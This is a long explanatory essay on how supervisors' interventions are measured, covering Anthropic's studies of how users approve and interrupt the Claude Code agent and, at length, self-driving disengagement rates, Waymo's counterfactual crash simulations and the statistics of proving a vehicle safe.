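People sometimes intervene more often as they gain experience with a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent by their 750th session. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it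 stops.

Experienced users intervened in four more turns per hundred than less experienced users, an 80 percent increase, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described them as not intervening much more often. If experienced users were simply becoming complacent, one would expect them to intervene less often.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners and experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who checks every command can reject a bad one before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, the interruption rate rises as users gain experience, even if the agent stays the same. The beginner's rejections don't appear in the interruption count, although they may prevent just as much harm.

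The rise from 5 to 9 percent is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because factors other than skill may have contributed. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also a self-selected group, and they may have been using newer models by then.

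Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of expertise. A typical prompt from an expert in the task at hand set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Some of that gap arises because experts bring different work. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step on a five-point scale of expertise was still associated with 9 percent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41 percent, much less than the raw difference of 140 percent.

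The measure is partly circular, because one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent. It also counts how much the agent does between prompts rather than how often someone stops it. It is still good evidence that how much an agent does between human inputs depends on the supervisor.

Supervisors' experience affects the choice of denominator for an intervention rate. Suppose a beginner interrupts 5 percent of turns that average 5 actions each, and an expert interrupts 9 percent of turns that average 12. The expert interrupts nearly twice as often per turn but a quarter less often per action. These numbers are only an illustration, because they combine two studies that measured experience differently.

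Users also interrupted for a mix of reasons, which Anthropic had Claude classify. In 32 percent of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which resembles the stalled robot arm. In 19 percent, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. None of these last reasons suggests a fault in the agent.

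### Planting known hazards

A company can measure its supervisors' detection rate by staging hazards and counting how many the supervisors catch. The test-track experiments did this with a balloon car and a garbage bag. Developers of self-driving cars already introduce faults deliberately for other purposes, and Song and colleagues note that researchers classify the resulting disengagements separately, as planned. To test a supervisor, the company must also keep the timing secret and have another way to prevent a crash, such as a second driver with their own controls.

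Suppose a company plants 50 hazards and its supervisors catch 45, for an estimated detection rate of 90 percent. If they also catch 9 real hazards per 10,000 miles, the estimated total is 9/0.9, or 10, so they miss about 1. But with only 50 trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. The estimated total then ranges from about 9.4 to 11.4, which is precise enough for many purposes. The estimated number of missed hazards ranges from about 0.4 to 2.4, a sixfold difference, and the missed hazards are the ones that threaten other people on the road. A company therefore needs many more trials to measure how safe its testing is than to track its policy's performance.

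The planted hazards must also be as hard to notice as the real ones. Supervisors may catch every cardboard pedestrian on a closed track and still miss a car that begins a left turn slightly too early. A new version of the policy will make different mistakes, so the company has to update the planted hazards and repeat the test.

Supervisors who know that a planted hazard may appear on any shift will probably watch more closely, which will raise the measured rate. This distorts a one-time test, but it is an advantage if the company keeps planting hazards, because supervisors then encounter hazards often enough to stay alert and the measured rate reflects how they actually work. The company must leave these planted events out of its published intervention rate.

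The same method can measure false alarms. In a simulator, a tester can show supervisors stretches of driving that ended safely without help and count how often they take over. This gives an estimate of *f* that doesn't depend on judging afterwards whether each takeover was needed.

### A second look at the logs

A company can also use recordings of ordinary driving to estimate how many problems its drivers miss, by having a second person review them without knowing when the driver took over. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

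Suppose the driver flags 40 hazards, the reviewer flags 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The driver caught 25 of the reviewer's 50 hazards, so her estimated detection rate is one half. If her 40 hazards are half of the total, the total is 80. The two lists contain 65 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 15 that neither person noticed. In general, the estimated total is the driver's count times the reviewer's count, divided by the number they share. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 67 to 92 for the total in this example.

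The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the reviewer is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the driver caught it. It also assumes that everything on the two lists is a real hazard and that the lists were matched correctly. The table uses hypothetical numbers to show how the estimate changes when one of these assumptions fails.

| Situation | Driver | Reviewer | Both | Estimated total | True total |
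|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 40 | 50 | 25 | 80 | 80 |
| Reviewer can see where the driver took over | 40 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| Takeovers make hazards look harmless on the recording | 40 | 40 | 15 | 107 | 80 |
| Ten of the driver's takeovers were precautionary | 40 | 50 | 25 | 80 | 60 |
| Half the hazards are obvious and half are subtle | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 | 100 |

A reviewer who can see when the driver took over will tend to agree with her, which makes the driver look more reliable than she is. But takeovers are hard to hide because a sudden change in the car's movement can reveal them. A takeover also stops the hazard from developing, so if the driver brakes early enough, the reviewer may see only a car slowing for a cyclist and flag nothing. Counterfactual simulation can help by showing the reviewer what the policy would probably have done if the driver had not taken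 over.

Precautionary takeovers inflate the total in a different way. In the table, the driver's detection rate of 25/50 is still correct, but the analyst applies it to 40 events, only 30 of which were hazards. Someone has to remove the false alarms before the analyst applies the rate.

When a driver's detection rate is estimated by comparison with a reviewer, the mixture of obvious and subtle hazards is probably the hardest source of error to avoid. If the driver and the reviewer, working independently, each catch 80 percent of 50 obvious hazards and 20 percent of 50 subtle ones, they will both catch the same 32 obvious hazards and 2 subtle ones. The driver therefore caught 34 of the reviewer's 50 hazards, which gives an estimated detection rate of 68 percent, although each person caught only half of all the hazards. Because some hazards are easy for everyone to see, this error usually makes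 supervisors look better than they are.

An analyst who can sort the hazards by difficulty can correct this by estimating each group separately. The estimate is 40 × 40/32 = 50 for the obvious hazards and 10 × 10/2 = 50 for the subtle ones, which add up to the true total of 100. But the second estimate rests on only two shared hazards, so one more or one fewer would change it to 33 or 100. Sorting also can't recover hazards that neither person could recognise, such as a near miss outside the cameras' view.

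It therefore helps if the two observers have different weaknesses. NVIDIA's co-pilots, who logged events from inside the test car, shared the driver's view and could hear her reactions, so a co-pilot's list would overlap too much with the driver's. Someone who later reviews recordings from every camera is a better choice, and a program that searches sensor data for close passes may be better still at finding what people overlook. The company can check the method by planting a known number of hazards in the recordings.

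## How takeovers relate to crashes

Estimates of the share of takeovers that prevent a crash range from about one in five to fewer than one in a thousand. Both of these figures come from the same company, whose engineers simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. The figures differ mostly because the engineers counted different sets of takeovers.

### Replaying a takeover without the human

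*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes how Waymo carries out a counterfactual simulation. For the employee who braked for a cyclist in the earlier example, the steps would be:

1. Reconstruct the scene. Engineers load the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration just before she braked, along with its sensor recordings.
2. Remove the takeover. They discard her braking and steering, and start the driving software in a simulator, using the version that was in the car that day.
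3. Let the policy continue. The software drives the simulated car for the next few seconds.
4. Model the other road users. A program checks whether the simulated car overlaps at any moment with the cyclist's recorded position. If it does, the engineers replace her recorded path with a modelled one, in which she brakes or swerves after a realistic reaction time.
5. Classify any contact. If the two still collide, the engineers estimate the severity from what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle.

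The fourth step matters because people react to what a car does. In Waymo's example, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and drives on. When engineers replay this without the operator, the car slows much more, and the vehicle behind hits it if that vehicle keeps to its recorded path. The real driver of that vehicle would probably have slowed too.

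If the simulation is accurate, an analyst can add the simulated crashes to the real ones to get the number of crashes the policy would have had alone, without knowing the supervisor's detection rate. In the earlier table, the baseline and relaxed supervisors watched the same policy, which would crash once per 10,000 miles if unsupervised. Over that distance, an analyst would expect 0.95 simulated crashes and 0.05 real ones with the baseline supervisor, and 0.6 and 0.4 with the relaxed one, so the total is one in both cases. Precautionary takeovers add nothing to the total, because the replay ends without contact. The analyst only has to leave out crashes that a takeover caused, which may include the 2018 motorcycle collision.

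### What Google and Waymo found

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in December 2016, used an early form of this method in its reports to California. Its simulations produced the 13 collisions for the period to November 2015 and the nine for the following year mentioned earlier. In its second report, Waymo (2016) said safe operation required 0.16 takeovers per 1,000 miles in the first period and 0.13 in the second, or about 68 and 80 takeovers. Roughly 19 percent of the takeovers in the first period and 11 percent in the second would therefore have ended in contact.

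In the same report, the headline disengagement rate fell fourfold, mostly because disengagements triggered by the car's own fault detection fell by 89 percent per mile. Takeovers by drivers fell by only 19 percent per mile, much less than simulated collisions did.

Waymo's 2020 paper covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven without anyone behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. Waymo counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car.

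| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10 percent chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10 percent chance of injury, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Twenty of the contacts actually happened. In two of them the operator had already taken over, but Waymo counted the simulated version because the simulation showed a worse collision without the takeover. Leaving aside the one contact in driverless operation, the operators prevented 27 contacts and failed to prevent 19. Their success rate of 59 percent is low partly because in at least 13 of the 19 another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, and a takeover could hardly have helped.

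More than 99.9 percent of disengagements resulted in no contact when simulated. The other 29 did, so there must have been more than 29,000 in all, or at least one every 210 miles. The paper counts any exit from autonomous mode, including routine ones, which the California reports left out. Waymo's 2016 report mentions many thousands of disengagements a year, of which only 124 were reportable. The share of disengagements that prevented a crash can therefore be one in five or less than one in a thousand, depending on which disengagements are counted.

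*New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog, estimates that a good human driver would have about 40 to 60 events, most of them small dings, over the distance in which Waymo counted 47 contacts. By count alone, Waymo's cars were about as good as a good driver. The post calls them superhuman because it considers none of the events Waymo's fault. Waymo attributes nearly all of them to other people's errors, but cautions that right of way doesn't settle responsibility. In four simulated collisions, its car turned right across a vehicle that was trying to pass on that side. The other driver was probably in the wrong, but a careful human might have anticipated the collision, as the operator evidently did each time.

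### Where the simulation can go wrong

Whether a simulated crash happens can depend on how the other driver is assumed to react. In one of Waymo's five simulated collisions with an airbag deployment, a car came the wrong way down the road late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped completely, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. This assumption counted against the company, since assuming a more alert driver would have removed one of the most serious events from the data.

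Waymo's reaction models also give a single response to each situation. Suppose 70 percent of cyclists would react quickly enough to avoid a collision and 30 percent would not. A model of a typical cyclist would produce no collision, though the expected number is 0.3. Over 100 similar takeovers, the simulation would miss 30 collisions. It could also overcount collisions if the typical reaction were slightly too slow. Waymo acknowledges that a model could include a range of responses, but says it chose the simpler version for transparency.

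Using the reaction models only when the first replay shows an overlap creates a less obvious bias. The models can turn a collision into a near miss, but they are never run on replays that wrongly show no contact. If the employee's sudden braking made the cyclist swerve away, the recorded path includes that swerve. The simulated car might then pass through the space she left without touching her, even though she would have stayed in its way if nobody had braked.

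Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because Waymo owns the driving software, the recordings and the reaction models. Waymo also has an interest in a low count. Of the 17 contacts with a meaningful chance of injury, 13 were simulated, so the most important part of the estimate depends most on Waymo's own tools. Waymo calls such simulations informative but not definitive.

The choice of takeovers to replay matters too. Waymo says it analyses every disengagement, which is the right approach, and the 2020 paper covers all of them. But according to Khan and colleagues, Waymo left takeovers out of its public California reports when its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened. Outsiders could not replay those takeovers to check Waymo's judgement.

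Waymo replayed each takeover with the software the car was using at the time. Engineers had since used the 2019 disengagements to improve the software, so testing the newer version on the same events could have made it look safer than it was. The results therefore describe the 2019 policy, not the one Waymo was about to deploy.

### Converting disengagements into collisions

If someone knows how often a car disengages and what share of disengagements would have ended in a collision, the conversion is simple:

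miles per collision = miles per disengagement ÷ share that would have ended in a collision

At one disengagement per 60,000 miles, there would be one collision per 750,000 miles if 8 percent of disengagements would otherwise have ended in a collision, and one per 3 million miles if 2 percent would have. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives this range for Waymo and concludes that its collision rate is lower than that of human drivers. The paper attributes the 2 to 8 percent to industry estimates based on Waymo's simulation data, but it cites Waymo's general safety page. Without a traceable source for the percentages, the result illustrates the calculation but is not evidence about Waymo's cars.

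The 60,000-mile figure is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues report 119 Waymo disengagements in California in 2023, while Khan and colleagues count 212 in the state's data. With 212 disengagements over the same mileage, the range would be about 420,000 to 1.7 million miles. The mileage may also be a mix-up, since Chen and colleagues give 7.14 million miles both for Waymo's California testing that year and for a separate study of its driverless cars.

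Even if the disengagement rate and the share of disengagements that would have led to a collision are both accurate, they must refer to the same kind of disengagement. Suppose an analyst applied the share from Waymo's Phoenix data, less than 0.1 percent, to a rate of one reported disengagement per 60,000 miles. The estimate would be at most one collision every 60 million miles, but Waymo's simulations in Phoenix produced a contact about every 210,000 miles. Differences between the years and cities could explain some of the gap, but most of it comes from applying a share calculated mainly from routine disengagements to a rate of serious ones.

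The formula also omits crashes that happen despite the supervisor. Adding the 18 actual outcomes in Phoenix to the 29 simulated ones raises the total by 62 percent.

### Do fleets that disengage more also crash more?

Other studies look for a statistical link between disengagements and real crashes. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) covers 12 manufacturers' California reports from September 2014 to November 2016. The 144 cars in the data drove 1,116,605 miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes, or one crash for every 127 disengagements. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that Favarò and colleagues (2018) found one crash for every 178 disengagements in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*.

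Song and colleagues report that only 23 percent of the 42 crashes in Banerjee and colleagues' study involved a disengagement. That is about 10 crashes, or one for every 550 disengagements. Even in those cases, the driver may have taken over because a crash was already coming. These ratios therefore do not give the chance that a disengagement leads to a crash, although people often read them that way and Banerjee and colleagues write that 42 of the disengagements led to accidents.

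Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes that happened between 2015 and 2019. About a quarter included a disengagement, and in 68 percent of those the collision came immediately after it. These figures don't show that disengaging is dangerous, because the study included only sequences that ended in a crash and left out the tens of thousands of disengagements that didn't lead to one.

Crashes tend to accumulate along with disengagements, but mileage can explain that. Song and colleagues cite studies in which cumulative disengagements and crashes both rose with cumulative test miles. Two running totals that can only grow will nearly always correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

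Comparing companies helps separate the effects. The table covers every company with at least 100 disengagements in Banerjee and colleagues' data, with both reporting periods combined.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google) | 1,060,200 | 464 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 572 | 29 | 1 |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 17 | 0 |
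| Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 28 | 14 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 24 | 1 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 564 | 0 |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 1,078 | 0 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 331 | 0 |

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had almost two thirds of all the disengagements and no reported crashes, while Waymo had 9 percent of the disengagements and 60 percent of the crashes. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz drove so little that even at Waymo's crash rate their expected total would have been only 0.1 crashes, so this difference isn't evidence that disengagements prevent crashes.

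Cruise and Delphi disengaged about equally often per mile, but Cruise had 14 crashes and Delphi had one, even though Cruise drove half as far. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A better explanation is that Cruise tested in San Francisco's dense traffic, which the disengagement rate did not reflect.

The rates don't move together over time either. Between Waymo's two reporting periods, disengagements per mile fell by three quarters, while crashes rose from 21 to 25 per million miles. The rise could easily be chance, but crashes certainly didn't fall as much as disengagements did. Across all companies, Song and colleagues found that 43 percent of the crashes from 2015 to 2019 happened in 2019, when the cars drove 43 percent of the miles, so the crash rate that year was about the same as in the earlier years combined.

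The correlation between takeovers and crashes also depends on how watchful the safety drivers are. A more hazardous policy tends to cause more of both, but a more watchful driver takes over more often and has fewer crashes. Dividing by mileage removes neither effect, so a researcher could find a positive correlation, a negative one or none.

Supervision also changes which types of crash occur. In Waymo's Phoenix data, 14 of the 18 actual contacts were rear-end collisions, compared with only 2 of the 29 simulated contacts, which takeovers prevented. Most of the simulated contacts were sideswipes or collisions at an angle, typically between turning and crossing vehicles. In California, Song and colleagues found that 62 percent of crashes were rear-end collisions and that the test car had stopped in 41 percent. The number of takeovers is unlikely to predict how often other drivers hit a stationary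 car from behind.

Khan and colleagues' 2024 study for the US Department of Transportation analysed only the causes of disengagements, so it does not show how they relate to crashes. The researchers plan to compare disengagements with crash data next, matching events by features such as cause, driving scenario and location. That is a better test than comparing totals, since it could show whether the prediction errors that lead to takeovers also lead to crashes. But the reports make matching difficult, because the 14,778 disengagements from 2022 and 2023 have only 542 distinct descriptions, and Apple alone filed well over half of the disengagements.

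### Crash rates without a driver

Once a company removes its safety drivers, it can measure crashes directly. Nobody in the car can prevent a crash, so the company doesn't have to estimate how often drivers catch the policy's mistakes, correct for nervous drivers who take over unnecessarily, or simulate what would have happened without a takeover. The crash count still reflects the whole service, including remote assistants, rather than the policy alone.

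In *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported on Waymo's first million driverless miles in California and Arizona. There were no reported injuries, and two collisions were comparable to those in a national database of police-recorded crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. A later comparison by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.14 million miles. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that police-reported crashes and injury crashes were both less than half as frequent as for human drivers. Both sets of results are early, as Waymo has since claimed more than 270 million driverless miles.

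Waymo's researchers were again studying Waymo's cars, but this evidence is easier to check than a replay because a police report or a tow leaves a record outside the company. Human crashes are harder to count. People don't report many small scrapes, so a comparison that counts every contact will make a robotaxi look worse than it is. Using only police-reported or injury crashes reduces this problem but leaves fewer events to count. Waymo's *First million rider-only miles* (2023) adds that comparisons between automated systems have to account for road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. Comparisons with human drivers have to do the same, because people also drive through the heavy rain and dust storms that Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix avoided.

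Driverless results can also be used to check the accuracy of the earlier simulations. The supervised miles in Phoenix imply about 7.5 contacts per million miles without an operator, or half a contact in 65,000 miles. Waymo's driverless cars had one contact in that distance, when another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. That is compatible with the prediction, but also with a true rate several times higher or lower. A larger comparison, with the prediction published before the safety drivers were removed, would be a much better reason to trust counterfactual simulation than any argument about reaction models.

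The public has to share the road with driverless cars before anyone can calculate their crash rate directly. A company can limit the risk to the public by starting with few driverless rides. In early 2020, Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, of which only 5 to 10 percent were driverless. But when it decided to expand, it had about 94 supervised miles for every driverless one, so nearly all its evidence from the road still depended on its simulations of the takeovers.

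## What a rate can and cannot prove statistically

Even if a company counts every takeover correctly, its rate is still an estimate from a limited number of miles, driven on particular roads with particular versions of the software. Standard statistical methods can estimate how far chance might have moved the rate, but they do not correct for a change of roads or software, which can matter much more.

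### California's last yearly figures

The counts in this table cover testing from December 2024 to November 2025, except for Nuro's figures for the year before. They come from Consumer Watchdog (2026), which published them to criticize Uber's plan to launch robotaxis with Nuro's technology.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
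| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |

The California DMV's announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), gives a total for all permit holders but no company figures. The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, about half of that total. Other companies may have driven the rest, or some of it may be driverless testing that Consumer Watchdog left out. The state's total is compatible with Consumer Watchdog's figures but does not confirm them.

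The intervals are based on the assumption that disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate per mile, so the count over a fixed distance follows a *Poisson distribution*. For Zoox, the lower limit on the expected count is 12.2, at which the chance of 20 or more disengagements is 2.5 percent. The upper limit is 30.9, at which the chance of 20 or fewer is 2.5 percent. Dividing Zoox's mileage by these limits gives 99,000 and 39,000 miles per disengagement. If the assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way for many fleets would contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

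Zoox's interval is wide because it had few disengagements. A better policy would have even fewer over the same distance, making the interval wider relative to the rate. Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* shows that estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events, however many miles it takes to collect them. At its 2025 rate, Zoox would need 5.8 million miles to collect 96 disengagements. That would take nearly five years at that year's pace, and its software would probably change many times in that period.

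An average is also easy to misread. Nuro's mean distance between disengagements was 646 miles, and Consumer Watchdog wrote that Nuro "was unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". But if disengagements happened at random, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

Disengagements are probably not independent, though. Cars that run the same software may fail at the same roadworks every morning until engineers fix the problem or the roadworks end. If Waymo's 174 disengagements came in batches of four with a shared cause, there would be only about 44 independent events, and Waymo's interval would be roughly twice as wide. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

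### What the gap between Waymo and Zoox does not show

Waymo's disengagement rate was about three times Zoox's, and the two intervals are far apart. If the true rates had been equal, we would expect Zoox to have had about 52 of the two companies' 194 disengagements, but it had 20, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Ruling out chance as the explanation for Zoox's lower disengagement rate does not show that its cars are safer, or even that they drive better. The companies may have tested on different roads and with more or less cautious drivers, and each decided for itself which takeovers the rule required it to report. If two thirds of Waymo's disengagements were precautionary ones that Zoox would not have reported, a comparable count for Waymo would be 58, or one per 57,700 miles, almost the same as Zoox's rate.

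If Waymo and Zoox had each driven ten times as far under the same conditions, the intervals would be narrower, but the reasons for the gap would be just as uncertain.

### Better on both kinds of road, worse overall

Comparing Nuro with itself removes some of these difficulties. Its disengagements per mile more than tripled in a year, again far more than chance would explain. Consumer Watchdog called the testing results unsuccessful, which may be right, but a change of roads can hide an improvement, as the rainier miles did in the earlier example.

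Suppose a policy needs one takeover per 20,000 miles on highways and one per 1,000 in the city. Its successor needs one per 30,000 and one per 1,500, so it goes 50 percent further between takeovers on both kinds of road. At the same time, the company shifts its testing from 80 percent highway miles to 80 percent city miles. The table gives the takeovers expected in 100,000 miles.

| | Highway takeovers | City takeovers | Total | Miles per takeover |
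|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, 80% highway | 4 | 20 | 24 | 4,170 |
| New policy, 20% highway | 0.7 | 53.3 | 54 | 1,850 |
| New policy, 80% highway | 2.7 | 13.3 | 16 | 6,250 |

The published figure would fall from 4,170 to 1,850 miles, although it would have risen to 6,250 on the old mix of roads. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A company that moves its testing from the city to the highway can also report progress even though its policy has got worse on both.

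Nuro's drop could have a similar cause, or its policy could have got worse, or its drivers could have become more cautious. To tell these apart, an analyst would need Nuro's mileage by type of road, which the reports do not contain. A confidence interval around 646 miles would not separate them, because it describes the average for whatever mix of driving Nuro did.

### What a clean record proves

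Serious crashes are so rare that a company may have none to count. A clean record still limits how high the true rate can be. If events happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is about *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. That chance drops to 5 percent when *rn* is 3, so with 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible rate after no events in *n* miles ≈ 3/*n*

A newcomer that drives 6,000 miles without a disengagement can therefore claim only that its rate is below one per 2,000 miles. To show that it matches Zoox's average, it would need to drive about 180,000 miles without one.

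Deaths are rare, so the required distance is long. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes pedestrians and motorcyclists. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, all of which must be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. One death therefore does not show that a company's car is worse than a human driver, but the company would need more miles to settle the question. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were about as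 safe as human drivers.

Injury and crash rates take far fewer miles to test. By the same rule, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate. Any large fleet will have some of both, but Kalra and Paddock's figures show why Waymo could publish meaningful injury comparisons long before it could say much about deaths.

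All these calculations assume that the car and its driving conditions don't change. Waymo claims more than 270 million driverless miles, close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but it accumulated them with many versions of its software and in a growing number of cities. Miles with a safety driver are even weaker evidence, because a clean record then reflects the car and driver together.

### Adding evidence from outside the road test

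Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the required distance by using what an assessor knows before road testing starts. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, which the test results then update. The usual method needs a probability for every possible rate. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail, and when a test has produced no deaths, the invented details can largely determine the answer.

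Their alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, requires the assessor to state only a target death rate, how confident she is that the car already meets it, and a floor that no car could beat because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

In their main example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that they have succeeded. The worst prior puts the other 10 percent on a car just slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car hardest to rule out with a clean record. The assessor's odds in favour of the safe car are then 9 to 1. To be 95 percent confident, she needs 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply her odds by 2.1.

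Over 69 million miles, the safe car would have a 99 percent chance of causing no deaths and the unsafe one a 47 percent chance. The ratio of these chances is 2.1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough to conclude that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident has to multiply her odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

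The method requires fewer miles because of its prior, which is also the part most open to doubt. In the favourable case, the assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that a new kind of car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is a remarkably strong assumption. Driving 69 million miles then raises her confidence to 95 percent. If she had started at 95 percent, the formula would have required no road testing.

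Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting the prior confidence with a separate safety system that does not rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify a simple system by conventional methods. The proportion of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults would then give a starting level of confidence, and simulated driving without failures could raise it. Zhao and colleagues concede that justifying a strong enough prior for cars still needs research. A safety system's effectiveness can also depend on the network it guards. In the simulated emergency braking described earlier, the share of crashes prevented fell as the network changed.

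The method requires more miles than RAND's approach once deaths occur. To show that cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles even with the 90 percent prior, while RAND's approach requires about 5 billion. I don't think this is a defect, since the extra miles are needed to avoid favourable assumptions that the assessor cannot defend.

### Why a good trend cannot vouch for the latest update

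Learned policies change often, so Zhao and colleagues extended their method to estimate how much the old miles still count after a change. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers replace it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's miles count for B, and B needs no more. If she is 99 percent sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than A needed, because her strong prior belief was about A and she is less sure how B compares.

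A company might hope to fill this gap by extending its disengagement trend with *reliability growth models*, like those that Zhao and colleagues fitted to Waymo's record. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted several to the disengagements of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019, and treated a lower rate as a sign of a more reliable system. In one common model, named after Musa and Okumoto, the rate at time *t* is:

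rate = *b* / (1 + *a*·*b*·*t*)

Here *b* is the rate at the start and *a* controls how quickly it declines. Both must be positive, so the curve can only go down, and an analyst who uses this model has assumed improvement before looking at the data. Hong and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve whose rate can rise, partly to check whether the standard formulas were adequate.

Waymo's disengagement rate did not fall steadily in later years. Its cars averaged about 12,100 miles per disengagement in Hong and colleagues' data. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, gives 29,945 miles for the following year, but by 2025 the average had fallen to 19,234. This drop does not necessarily mean that the policy got worse, because the test fleet had become a small and probably unusual part of Waymo's driving. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless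 taxi usage in California*, driverless taxis were carrying passengers nearly five million miles a month in the state by September 2025, and only Waymo was running such a service. That monthly distance exceeds the test miles Waymo reported for the whole year.

Zhao and colleagues accept growth models for planning but not for judging safety, because a downward trend does not mean that every update was an improvement. Judging safety requires a forecast for the version now on the road, and the model has no data on that version. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until failures began to occur sooner than predicted.

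Suppose an update makes a potentially fatal error ten times as common, from once per 10 million miles to once per million. At Waymo's 2025 test mileage, there would be an even chance of seeing no such error in the first eleven weeks. Over a full year, the update would add about three. Even if the safety drivers caught all of them, the yearly disengagement count would rise only from 174 to 177, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

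Zhao and colleagues do accept the trend as one source for the prior in their own method. The company would have to correct its log for false alarms and missed hazards, and also show that past forecasts made with 99 percent confidence were right about 99 percent of the time. Researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

### The freeway ban

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways over a hazard that was barely visible in the company's overall safety record. Waymo had begun offering driverless freeway rides to some passengers on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In May 2026 it suspended them because cars had driven into freeway construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Engadget's *Waymos are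 starting to run on freeways again* reported that service resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

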